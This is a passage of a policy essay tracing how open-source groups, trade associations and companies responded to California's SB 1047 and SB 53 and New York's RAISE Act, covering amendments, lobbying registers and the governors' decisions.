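On 15 August the bill left the Assembly Appropriations Committee with a long set of changes. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill, listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. His account is a supporter's, but the final text confirms the main points:

- The penalty of perjury went, and annual certificates became "statements of compliance".
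- "Reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance".
- The Frontier Model Division disappeared, and an existing state agency took over the power to set thresholds.
- Nobody would become a developer under the law by spending less than $10 million on fine-tuning, and no agency could lower that figure.
- A developer would answer only for harms that its model had caused or "materially enabled".
- Developers would record their tests before release, where earlier drafts had made them specify the tests before training.
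- Companies had to publish redacted versions of their safety protocols and audit reports.

Several of these changes closely match the objections in the letters. Dropping perjury answered the EFF's complaint about criminal penalties. Replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" went a long way towards meeting Mozilla's objection, because developers would be judged on what a sensible developer would have done rather than on what they could promise about the outcome. The words "materially enabled" did much the same for the word-processor problem. In Calvin's example, the original developer would not be liable if a malicious user could have built an equally dangerous model from scratch.

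The final text also dropped the auditor's certificate, the feature that had most resembled a licence. Auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, but developers would no longer need their approval to release a model. The bill still banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk.

The EFF still had a point about the bill's unclear drafting. The bill made the original developer responsible for "derivatives" of its model, and its definition of that term included the $10 million figure. Read literally, the definition covered a copy that someone had fine-tuned for more than $10 million but not one fine-tuned for a few thousand, which is far more common. A court would probably have tried to make sense of the definition.

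The changes pleased Anthropic, a closed developer, more than the open-source groups. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* reported that they followed Anthropic's suggestions, and Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic then became more supportive. OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, a start-up investor, criticized the bill and had registered lobbyists working on it. OpenAI wanted federal rules, and Wiener replied that he would welcome a strong federal law that replaced his, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024).

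After the bill passed, Mozilla thanked Wiener for "many of the positive changes" but remained "deeply concerned" and asked Governor Newsom to pursue alternatives. The only provision it named was the power to set thresholds, which it said came without any statutory requirement to update them as AI proved safe. The final text seems to contradict this, because it required the agency to revise the thresholds every year so that they applied to models posing a significant risk. Mozilla gave this provision only as an example, so it may have had other objections, but its statement doesn't mention the new duty to publish safety protocols, the part of the bill most like the later SB 53.

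Critics also continued to object to making developers responsible for what users do. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* quotes a defender of open-source AI who called it an undue burden to make developers assure the state about how others would use their products. By then the bill no longer contained the word "assurance", but it still required developers to consider derivatives. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, and its allies asked Newsom to veto the bill.

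Support in the legislature also shrank. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, but approved the softened version only 30 to 9 on 29 August. The votes alone don't show why, but the bill had attracted much more lobbying and press attention by then, which may explain the drop better than its text does.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Bloomberg Law's *AI Whistleblower Measure Approved by California Senate Panel* (2025) attributes the veto to the burden on California's dominant AI industry. In his veto message, he also argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

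The AI Alliance and the Chamber of Commerce had made a similar argument about high-risk uses when they asked legislators to regulate applications instead of model development. But Newsom did not take up the complaint that open developers lose control of their models on release, and his point about size ran against those developers' interests. SB 1047 exempted almost all of them because their models were too small or cost too little to train, and a law that followed his reasoning about small models could have covered many more.

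## How did they receive California's SB 53?

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a panel of experts how the state should regulate the largest models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the panel, called the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Li had publicly criticised SB 1047 in 2024, partly over its effect on open-source development. The panel published its final report in June 2025, and Senator Wiener then rewrote his new bill, SB 53, based on it.

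### What the Working Group advised

The group asked policymakers to focus on marginal risk, much as Mozilla and its allies had, and to compare AI models with older technology such as search engines.

The group also wanted AI developers to publish the risks they find and what they do about them, because developers know the most about their own models. According to the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the group compared developers with the tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. It proposed requiring developers to report serious incidents and allowing users to do so. It also suggested protecting employees who report a danger even when the company has broken no law.

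In its July analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted the group's reasons for outside testing, which are that outsiders are more numerous and more varied than a company's own testers and have no commercial ties to it. Open-weight models fit this advice well, because anyone with enough hardware can test them without the developer's permission.

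A law could follow all of this advice without stopping anyone from releasing a model. The group was less sure how to decide whom such a law should cover. It thought the amount of computing used in training worked best as an easy first filter. It warned against thresholds based on the company itself, because DeepSeek had shown that a small firm could build an influential and possibly risky model. Legislators used both computing and company thresholds.

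### How the bill grew and then shrank

At first SB 53 only protected whistleblowers and planned CalCompute, the public computing cluster from SB 1047. That version was fairly close to what the EFF had asked for in 2024, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0 on 28 May 2025. On 8 July Wiener added disclosure rules requiring large developers to publish a safety protocol "in specific detail" and a transparency report for each model, and to report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General.

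Eight days later the Assembly privacy committee added more requirements, with Wiener's agreement. Developers would also have to publish the capability levels at which they would consider a model dangerous. From 2030 they would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own protocol and whether it was clear enough to check. The auditor could not block a release, so the audit requirement was much further from a licence than the auditor's certificate in the June 2024 draft of SB 1047.

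The committee's staff considered open models when they addressed shutdown, the duty that had most upset the AI Alliance in 2024. They proposed that a developer should only disclose whether it could shut down the copies it controlled. They wrote that nobody could fully shut down an open-weight model "under any circumstance", so the disclosure would apply only to developers who kept control. The staff took this point from the fight over SB 1047, and no open-source group on the register had to make it again.

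Wiener then negotiated for most of the summer. Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the committee that the last amendments resulted from talks with the governor's administration and other interested parties, according to a transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Those amendments, dated 5 September, cut the bill heavily.

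| Provision | Before the September cuts | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Who can change the law's scope | The Attorney General, by regulation | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
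| Theft or unauthorised modification of weights | Reportable in every case | Reportable if someone dies or is injured |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Ability to shut down a model | Disclosed by developers who control it | Not mentioned |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Left out |

The committee heard the bill again on 11 September and approved it 12 to 1. The Assembly passed it the next day. That evening, before the official roll call was available, the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) reported a vote of 45 to 7. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists 59 members in favour, probably because members can add their votes after the count. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 29 to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed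 the bill on 29 September.

The final Senate vote on SB 53 was almost the same as the one on SB 1047, even though open-source groups were much less visible in 2025 than in 2024. The votes are therefore a poor guide to what those groups thought.

### The law as enacted

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as a person who has trained one or started to. The count includes operations used for the developer's later fine-tuning and other changes. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

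Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a model and report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it has a defence if it spoke reasonably and in good faith. The whistleblower section also applies to every frontier developer.

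Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it every year. They must publish and justify any material change to it within 30 days. Their transparency reports must summarise the risk assessments they carried out, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

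The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, according to the copy of the statute in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty. A small open developer that trained a model above the computing threshold and never published its report would break the law, but this clause sets no fine for it.

The law treats open and closed developers alike when they release a model. It counts making a model available for others to modify or copy as deployment, so posting weights online requires the same report as launching a paid service. The law mostly doesn't cover people who adapt a downloaded model. A frontier developer must have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations, which on the natural reading excludes someone who fine-tunes another company's model on a few rented chips.

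"Catastrophic risk" covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped the control of its developer or user. The July version of the bill also counted models that only assisted in a cyberattack. The change matters a lot to open developers, who had complained in 2024 about being held responsible for what strangers did with their models. A hacker who directs an open model step by step no longer creates a catastrophic risk under the law, unless the model also escapes control. The main kind of deliberate human misuse still covered is using a model to help with weapons.

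The law also adopts part of the marginal-risk test. A developer can ignore the risk from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model). This is weaker than the test Mozilla and its allies wanted, because answers available from a rival's chatbot do not count.

SB 53 omits most of what the critics had attacked in SB 1047. It does not ban risky releases, require a shutdown capability or make computing companies identify their customers. No officer has to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and no agency can change the thresholds. According to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a client note from the law firm Latham & Watkins, the act imposes no downstream liability on developers. The act also leaves other liability laws unchanged.

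CalCompute survived only as a plan for a computing cluster. A consortium must deliver a framework for it by 1 January 2027, but only if legislators fund the work. At the September hearing Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, another co-sponsor, argued for the cluster by comparing Stanford's roughly 300 specialised AI chips with Microsoft's 1.8 million. She said CalCompute had received nearly universal support in both years.

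### Who was on the register

The Assembly privacy committee's September analysis lists 56 supporters, although three of the names are versions of Encode. Many supporters work on AI safety, such as the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Others are children's advocates, trade unions and small technology firms. Anthropic is the only frontier developer on the list. It told the committee that the bill would formalise what it and other laboratories already did, and it preferred disclosure to what it called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of 2024.

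Two digital-rights groups had registered as "support if amended" on SB 1047. Only one of them, Oakland Privacy, is on the September list for SB 53, now simply as a supporter. The list also includes the Center for Digital Democracy and the Public Interest Privacy Center, which both work on privacy. The best-known digital-rights groups are absent.

The committee listed nine opponents, all of them business or trade associations. The Business Software Alliance, Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Los Angeles County Business Federation opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Insights Association, which represents market researchers, opposed it unless it was amended.

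| Organisation | SB 1047 in 2024 | SB 53 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Oakland Privacy | Registered as support if amended | Registered support |
| EFF | Registered as support if amended, but wrote that it could not support the bill as written | Not on the register |
| Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face | Not on the June register; sent a joint letter of objections in August | Not on the register |
| AI Alliance | Not on the June register; published a statement in opposition | Not on the register |
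| Andreessen Horowitz | Not on the June register; criticised the bill and had lobbyists working on it | Not on the register |
| GitHub | Not on the June register | Not on the register |
| Anthropic | Suggested amendments and became more supportive after August | Registered support by September |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Wrote against the bill for a coalition | Opposed unless amended |
| Business Software Alliance | Registered opposition | Registered opposition by September |
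| Chamber of Progress | Asked Newsom for a veto | Registered opposition |

Although these groups are not on the register, they could have commented on SB 53 outside the committee process, as most of them did on SB 1047.

The lists also contain mistakes. The Senate's list, verified on 9 September, leaves out Chamber of Progress, even though the same document quotes its letter for more than a page. In that letter, the group attacks a $100 million computing-cost threshold, which was not in the bill by September. The Assembly's list omits Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that is on the Senate's list and sent a representative to the Assembly hearing.

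Errors like these could easily leave one group off one list, but they are unlikely to have left the EFF, Mozilla, EleutherAI, Hugging Face and the AI Alliance off the July list, the Assembly's September list and the Senate's list. None of the five spoke at the September hearing, where only two witnesses on each side could testify at length but the chair invited anyone else in the room to state a name and a position. They probably took no formal position before the committee on the disclosure version of the bill.

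### What the trade associations wanted for open models

In the published analyses, only trade associations make arguments about open models. In July the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies wrote that the bill would make developers report incidents involving systems they did not control. They called this "infeasible" for the original developer and said it did not fit how people use either open or closed models. They also wanted the bill to say that a company that trains a model is not the developer of modified versions made by others.

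This was a reasonable objection to the July text. An open developer may never learn that someone has fine-tuned its model and caused harm with it, and the text was unclear about when the developer had to report such an event. The law still isn't explicit about this. But it requires a report only when a developer discovers an incident, which limits the problem, and the September amendments removed several kinds of incident in which nobody was harmed.

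By September the associations no longer called the reporting duty unworkable. They asked the legislature to clarify that a developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have "substantially modified". The legislature passed the 5 September text without that clarification, so a court or the Office of Emergency Services may have to decide whether the duties extend to those models.

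The associations got much of what they had asked for in July. They had objected to the Attorney General's power to redefine the law's scope, the whistleblower section's coverage of contractors, and the level of detail in published protocols, and legislators changed all three. The law also allows existing model cards to be used as transparency reports, as the associations had asked. The amended bill excused misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, which was close to the intent requirement they had proposed.

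They continued to oppose the bill unless it was amended further. In their September letter, they thanked Wiener for his amendments and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations, lighter penalties for paperwork errors and a more flexible deadline for reporting incidents. They still wanted the law to choose which models to cover by risk. They wrongly wrote that the bill covered models above the computing threshold only if the company's revenue reached $500 million. Smaller frontier developers also have the basic duties.

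The register is a crude measure of opposition because it does not reflect these changes to the bill. Between July and September the bill became narrower, yet the number of opponents rose from six to nine. The Business Software Alliance, the Consumer Technology Association and the Los Angeles County Business Federation may have been reacting to the audits and other additions of July, or they may have written late. The analyses do not quote their letters. The trade associations' position shows that they could always find something else to ask for, but it is weak evidence of whether open developers could accept the law.

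### Why were the open-source groups missing?

The obvious explanation is that SB 53 was narrower. But a bill can be narrower because it covers fewer developers or because it requires less of them, and these two possibilities fit the evidence differently.

SB 53 did not clearly cover fewer developers than SB 1047. Both bills used the same computing threshold, but SB 53 dropped the older bill's minimum training cost, so as computing gets cheaper its basic duties could apply to developers that SB 1047 would not have covered. SB 53's revenue test exempts smaller developers from the heavier duties and from fines, but it would not exempt Meta, then the most obvious American publisher of large open-weight models. Wiener named Meta, Google and OpenAI when he told the committee whom he wanted to bear the greater burden. EleutherAI's models were far too small for either bill to cover, but it had still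 objected to SB 1047.

SB 53 required much less of those developers. In 2024 the EFF, the AI Alliance and the group around Mozilla had all objected to making developers responsible for what users do with a model, and SB 53 mostly replaced that responsibility with a duty to describe and report. This is the best reason to think that the groups stayed off the register because they had less to object to. But it does not prove that they accepted the bill, because these documents do not show that any of them read it.

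Dropping the audits cannot explain why Mozilla or the EFF was absent from the July list, because the committee compiled that list before the audit clause went into the bill. The groups were still absent in September, after legislators had removed the clause. The 2024 letters had not objected to audits either. Removing the audits may still have mattered a good deal to Newsom or to the large companies.

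The same reasoning applies to the other September cuts. The July version of SB 53 still let the Attorney General change the definition of a large developer by regulation. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had attacked a similar power in SB 1047, but they did not register opposition to this one. It was weaker, because the Attorney General could only include well-resourced developers at the frontier. That limit may have satisfied them, or they may not have been following the bill. The disclosure rules were only eight days old when the committee printed its July list, so a group that disliked them might not have had time to write.

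Oakland Privacy also supported SB 53 by July. Staff often carry a group's position forward as a bill changes, so its letter may have been about the earlier version, which only protected whistleblowers and planned CalCompute. We therefore know that it preferred some version of SB 53 to SB 1047, but not whether the disclosure duties persuaded it.

DeepSeek's effect is harder to test. The Chinese company released R1, an open-weight model close to the American frontier, in January 2025. In principle, the release could have calmed the open-source side by making restrictions on American open models look futile and giving their defenders a strong argument about competition. But in the documents on SB 53, DeepSeek appears mostly as a reason to cover more companies, in the Working Group's report and the trade associations' letters. The documents don't include the nonprofits' reasoning, so nothing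 in the record shows that DeepSeek made them quieter.

Lobbying in Washington could plausibly explain how companies and investors responded to SB 53. Until 1 July 2025 Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws, and anyone who expected it to pass had little reason to spend money on a bill in Sacramento. The Senate removed the moratorium from its budget bill a week before Wiener added the disclosure rules. A focus on Washington might explain a slow response in July, but it explains less by September, when the trade associations had written twice. To know whether it also explains the nonprofits' response, we would need to know how they divided their time, which a register for one bill can't show. A good test would be whether they wrote to committees about other California AI bills that year. If they did, Washington was not what kept them away from SB 53.

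A lack of staff alone is a poor explanation for the absence of the EFF, Mozilla and Hugging Face, because Oakland Privacy, a volunteer group with fewer resources, registered in both years. This is especially true of the EFF, which had written to legislators about SB 1047. The absent groups may still have been able to take part but had more urgent work elsewhere. If so, they considered SB 53 less threatening than that work, which is weak evidence that they minded it less.

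Diane Dixon, the committee's vice-chair, raised the last explanation when she asked Wiener why the large platforms were not taking a position. He replied that he could not speak for them, and noted that the associations still opposed the bill unless it was amended. Google, Meta and OpenAI do not appear on any of the lists. Google and Meta stayed neutral under their own names, but the Computer & Communications Industry Association represented them on the opposing side.

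In 2024 the companies' campaign helped make SB 1047 famous. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, wrote that the bill attracted a "massive amount of media and lobbying attention". Many open-source developers probably first heard of it through that attention. With OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz off the register and fewer headlines, a small nonprofit had less reason to notice SB 53, let alone write about it. On this account, the groups' absence reflects the lack of publicity and is hardly any evidence of their principles.

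But the companies' neutrality probably depended on the bill's contents. Anthropic pointed out that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had already adopted approaches similar to its own safety framework and system cards. A law requiring them to continue added little burden, and fighting it publicly would have looked bad. If the lighter duties kept the companies quiet, and their silence kept the open-source groups away, then the narrower bill and the lack of publicity are parts of the same explanation, and the register doesn't show their separate effects.

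The evidence therefore rules out the dropped audits as the cause of the nonprofits' absence and makes a simple lack of capacity less likely. Lighter duties, the companies' neutrality, DeepSeek's emergence and the shift of attention to Washington are all possible explanations, but their effects cannot be separated because all four changes came after the summer of 2024.

New York's RAISE Act is a better comparison. The legislature passed it in June 2025, a few weeks before SB 53 gained its disclosure rules, so the groups faced the same Congress and Chinese competition, with the same number of staff. The bill was harsher than SB 53, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident and setting penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. If open-source organisations fought that bill, the conditions of 2025 cannot fully explain why they registered no position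 on SB 53.

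## Why did open-source organisations fight New York's RAISE Act?

The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched, publicly opposed the RAISE Act. It wrote to New York's legislative leaders on 10 June 2025, two days before the legislature passed the bill, and published a campaign page against it while Governor Kathy Hochul was deciding whether to sign. The Alliance therefore had time to oppose a state AI bill that summer, only weeks before it did not appear on the register for SB 53.

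The sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, presented their bill as a transparency law. Gounardes's New York State Senate press release, *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, listed the duty to publish safety protocols first among the bill's provisions. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a detailed blog post on the bill, called it "centrally a transparency bill". Most of the text fits that description, but one short clause limited which models a company could release.

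### What the legislature passed

Legislators rewrote the bill twice in its last month, with new versions on 16 May and 9 June, according to the Assembly's record at Plural Policy, a bill-tracking site. Most of the letters against the bill came before 9 June, so some of the provisions criticised in them were not in the final bill.

The version that passed, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. The act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or a smaller model distilled from such a model for more than $5 million. It exempted universities for academic research.

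Before deploying a frontier model, a company covered by the bill had to write a safety and security protocol, publish it with redactions and send a copy to the state. It also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and report any safety incident within 72 hours of learning about it. An open developer could meet most of these requirements.

The same section forbade a company to deploy a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model that committed a crime without meaningful human intervention. Deploying included making a model available for others to copy or modify, so the ban covered posting weights. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final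 stretch*, a news report from October 2025, described the clause as stopping a release when the company's own tests found an unreasonable risk. The text was stricter than that, because the Attorney General could have sued even if the company's tests had found nothing wrong, and a judge would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable.

So the RAISE Act, unlike SB 53, contained a release restriction much like the one in SB 1047.

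Under the June version of the bill, harm done by other people counted against the developer only if it met three conditions. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct had to be a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols. This test was much narrower than the one in the mid-May version published by the New York State Senate, which only required that the developer had made the harm substantially easier or more likely.

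The June test was still awkward for open models. A company that sells access can point to its filters and account bans as reasonable precautions. A company that has published its weights can't, and the bill did not specify whether it should have kept them private as a precaution. If a court had decided that it should have, open developers would nearly always have failed that part of the test. The word "probable" would still have protected them in most cases, because a mass-casualty attack is a possible result of releasing many models but a probable result of releasing very few. On that reading, the ban would have applied to a model that gave real help with a weapon, but not to most large open models.

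An open developer could not pass its duties on to its users either. If a company transferred all its intellectual property rights in a model, the new owner took over the duties. But an open licence gives users permission to use the model and leaves the rights with the developer.

The mid-May version also voided contract terms that waived liability for breaking the Act or shifted it to users in exchange for access. The June version dropped that clause and added one confirming that a developer could argue someone else was responsible.

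| Provision | RAISE Act, mid-May 2025 | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, 2026 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release at unreasonable risk | Barred | Barred | Not barred | Not barred |
| Harm done by third parties | Counted if the developer made it substantially easier or more likely | Counted if the developer was a substantial factor and the harm was foreseeable and preventable | No separate test | No separate test |
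| Contract terms that shift liability to users | Void | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Yearly independent audit | Required | None | None | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | None | Yes |
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on training | The same | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same as New York's 2026 version |
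| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent danger to life | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | The same | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |

### The AI Alliance's letter

The Alliance dated its letter the day after the final version of the bill appeared. It had evidently read that version, because it complained that the bill relied on "untested concepts" that were not in the May version, such as whether a developer could reasonably foresee and prevent harmful uses. So the Alliance opposed the bill even after legislators had removed the audits and the ban on waivers.

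AI Alliance (2025) mainly argued that the bill would probably act as a "de facto ban" on releasing large open-source models in New York, because developers would have to anticipate misuse even though the people who run a model decide how to use it. It expected developers to protect themselves by forbidding New York companies to use their free models. Those companies would then pay for closed models or make do with outdated ones, so the bill would hurt start-ups that it did not regulate.

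This prediction was plausible, because developers can easily add such a licence term. Meta had already refused to license the multimodal Llama 4 models to companies based in the European Union. But a licence term would not have helped much with the release ban, which applied to any frontier model operating in New York, because strangers could still have run copies there in breach of the licence.

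The Alliance also wrote that the bill made developers liable for harm they could not prevent, which was an overstatement. The bill gave injured people no new right to sue and left existing liability law as it was. The Attorney General could seek a penalty only for a breach of the Act's duties, such as releasing a model at unreasonable risk, and not for harm alone. The complaint about uncertainty was fairer, since a developer could not know which risks a judge would find unreasonable, and could not withdraw the weights if it guessed wrong.

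The Alliance's letter attacked the disclosure rules as well as the release ban. It said the rules would do nothing to make open models more secure or trustworthy, and that the safety protocol would add "layers of busy work" and distract developers from the risk work they already did. The objection to the protocol would apply almost unchanged to the safety framework in SB 53.

The Alliance had a point when it said the protocol lacked clear standards. The bill asked for "reasonable" protections that would "appropriately" reduce risk, but defined neither word. Ranjit Singh of Data & Society, a research institute, told Transformer that much would depend on how the Attorney General interpreted "reasonable". But clearer standards would have had to be more detailed, and other opponents disliked detail. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group that opposed the New York bill,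 told Stateline that California's bill would create an "overly prescriptive and burdensome framework".

The Alliance's third complaint was that the computing threshold was arbitrary, because developers keep finding ways to build strong models with less computing. It wrote that the bill was already obsolete. Its facts were sound, but they are a reason to cover more developers, including many open ones, as is Newsom's similar point in his veto of SB 1047. The Alliance did not suggest another measure.

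In 2024 the Alliance had asked California to add exceptions for open source and to make the bill's exemption achievable. It made no such proposals in its letter on the New York bill. The Alliance said the New York bill was not ready to move forward and offered to help find "the right approach", but did not describe one.

### Trade associations and investors

Nine signatories had written to the legislature a month earlier, on 12 May: Chamber of Progress, the Software & Information Industry Association, the Business Software Alliance, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), NetChoice, Engine (a nonprofit that speaks for start-ups), the think tanks TechFreedom and the R Street Institute, and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute in a personal capacity. Their letter, R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), does not mention open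 source.

The signatories objected to yearly audits, to duties that applied before release and to responsibility for misuse, which they compared to blaming a car maker for every road accident. They warned that the bill might require official approval of new models, but the version printed four days later did not. They also complained that the bill tied fines to a company's computing spending and headcount. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the early text set penalties of up to 15 percent of computing costs or $10,000 per affected employee. The mid-May version replaced the percentage with fixed sums but kept the $10,000 as compensation for each employee whom a company punished for reporting a danger. The complaint about headcount was therefore probably about the whistleblower section, though no signatory attacked that section by name.

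CCIA wrote again on 3 June, this time mainly about open models. CCIA (2025) argued that if a mechanic modifies an engine and it explodes, the mechanic is liable, not the engine maker. It added that voiding liability waivers would hurt open developers most. A company that sells access can negotiate with each large customer how to divide the risk, but an open developer rarely deals with its users and depends on the waiver in its licence.

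This was the best argument any of the trade associations made for open developers, though it overstated what the clause did. The clause voided only waivers of liability for breaking the Act, so an ordinary disclaimer in an open licence would have remained valid against other claims. Legislators removed the clause six days later and, in the same version, adopted the narrower test for harm done by third parties, which partly addressed the point about the mechanic. These changes closely match CCIA's two complaints, but that doesn't prove the letter caused them.

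New York investors had written to legislators on 29 May. Thirty people and one company signed the letter, which is printed in Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025). Ten of the people were from Union Square Ventures, and none was from Andreessen Horowitz. They praised the bill's aim but asked legislators to reconsider the audits and the liability provisions. They wrote that there were few qualified auditors, so requiring audits would cause delays and give an unproven auditing industry power over products. They also wrote that the bill would make it hard or impossible for individual developers and small teams to release open-source models. That was wrong, because the bill applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on training. Legislators removed the audit requirement on 9 June, so the investors got much of what they had asked for.

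### The campaign after the vote

The legislature passed the bill on 12 June, with a near-unanimous vote in the Senate, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. Governor Hochul had until the end of the year to act on it, whereas a California governor has weeks, so lobbyists targeted her office for six months.

On its campaign page, the AI Alliance repeated the case against the release ban and added some new objections. One was that a developer who distilled a smaller model from a frontier model would have to assess the smaller model's risks too. Another was that developers would have to report unauthorised use of their weights within 72 hours, which the Alliance called infeasible for open models. The Alliance was right that the wording fits open models badly, since it isn't clear what counts as unauthorised use of something that anyone may download. But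 it also claimed that developers would have to monitor what happened downstream, which the bill did not require. The 72 hours ran from when the developer learned of an incident, or of facts that gave it good reason to believe one had occurred.

Some errors on the page made the bill look broader than it was. The page claimed that there was no exception for research and development, but the bill's definition of deployment excluded using a model to develop or evaluate it. It also said that the bill covered developers who spent more than $5 million on a frontier model or a distilled one. The bill used that figure only to decide which distilled models counted, and the developer still had to have spent more than $100 million in total. This mistake would have worried start-ups that the bill did not cover.

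The Alliance also complained that the bill was too narrow. It said the exemption for universities left possible dangers from academic models unaddressed, though its own members include universities. It objected that smaller foreign developers could keep releasing models in the United States without any transparency about how they had made them. California's trade associations had made much the same argument, citing DeepSeek. The Alliance's objection is hard to reconcile with its claim that published safety protocols are busy work.

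Andreessen Horowitz fought the RAISE Act through the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group it backs. Transformer found in state records that the network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 for the year. One of them paid for "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting supporters and organising petitions. The network spent almost $60,000 on Google ads against the RAISE Act, which Google showed more than 6 million times, and between $57,000 and $70,000 on Facebook ads. This spending was aimed at several New York bills, including the RAISE Act, and came before the spending against Bores's campaign for Congress. The ads Transformer describes were about jobs and start-ups, and some gave readers a form letter to send to the governor.

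Bores said he had sent drafts to the leading AI companies a year earlier and some had given detailed comments. According to him, venture capital groups in California declined to propose changes and then spent money to kill the bill. He is not neutral, but his account also fits the Alliance's letter, which asked legislators to stop and offered no amendments.

### Nonprofits and digital-rights groups

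According to Transformer, the bill's supporters included trade unions, start-ups, investors and AI experts such as Geoffrey Hinton, and polls found that 84 percent of New Yorkers were in favour. Transformer named no digital-rights group among the supporters, but the EFF, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face signed none of the opposition letters.

The nonprofits that opposed the bill were mostly free-market groups, including R Street, TechFreedom and the libertarian Reason Foundation. The Reason Foundation complained in *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* that the Attorney General would get extraordinary discretion to decide what counts as an unreasonable risk. The EFF had made a related argument in California, where it feared that officials could demand records from computing companies. But the New York Attorney General could only have brought a case, which a court would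 have decided.

The digital-rights groups said nothing publicly about New York's bill, although it restricted releases and made developers consider what strangers would do with a model, a kind of requirement the EFF and Mozilla had both objected to in 2024. If those groups had been following state AI bills closely, they would probably have complained publicly. They may have written privately, and open letters are a less complete record than California's committee lists. Still, their absence in New York makes it more likely that they also ignored SB 53 because they were busy with other things, and less likely that they had read it and found it acceptable because it did not restrict releases.

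The AI Alliance, by contrast, attacked New York's bill, which restricted releases, but did not register against California's, which didn't. Both bills came up in the same summer, with the same Congress and the same Chinese competitors, so lighter duties explain its silence in California better than distraction does. However, the Alliance also did not register against SB 1047, which it publicly opposed, so a missing registration is weak evidence of its views.

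### What the governor changed

New York governors can sign a bill on condition that legislators later pass agreed changes, called chapter amendments. These range from technical corrections to much larger changes, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law firm Davis Polk reports that Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

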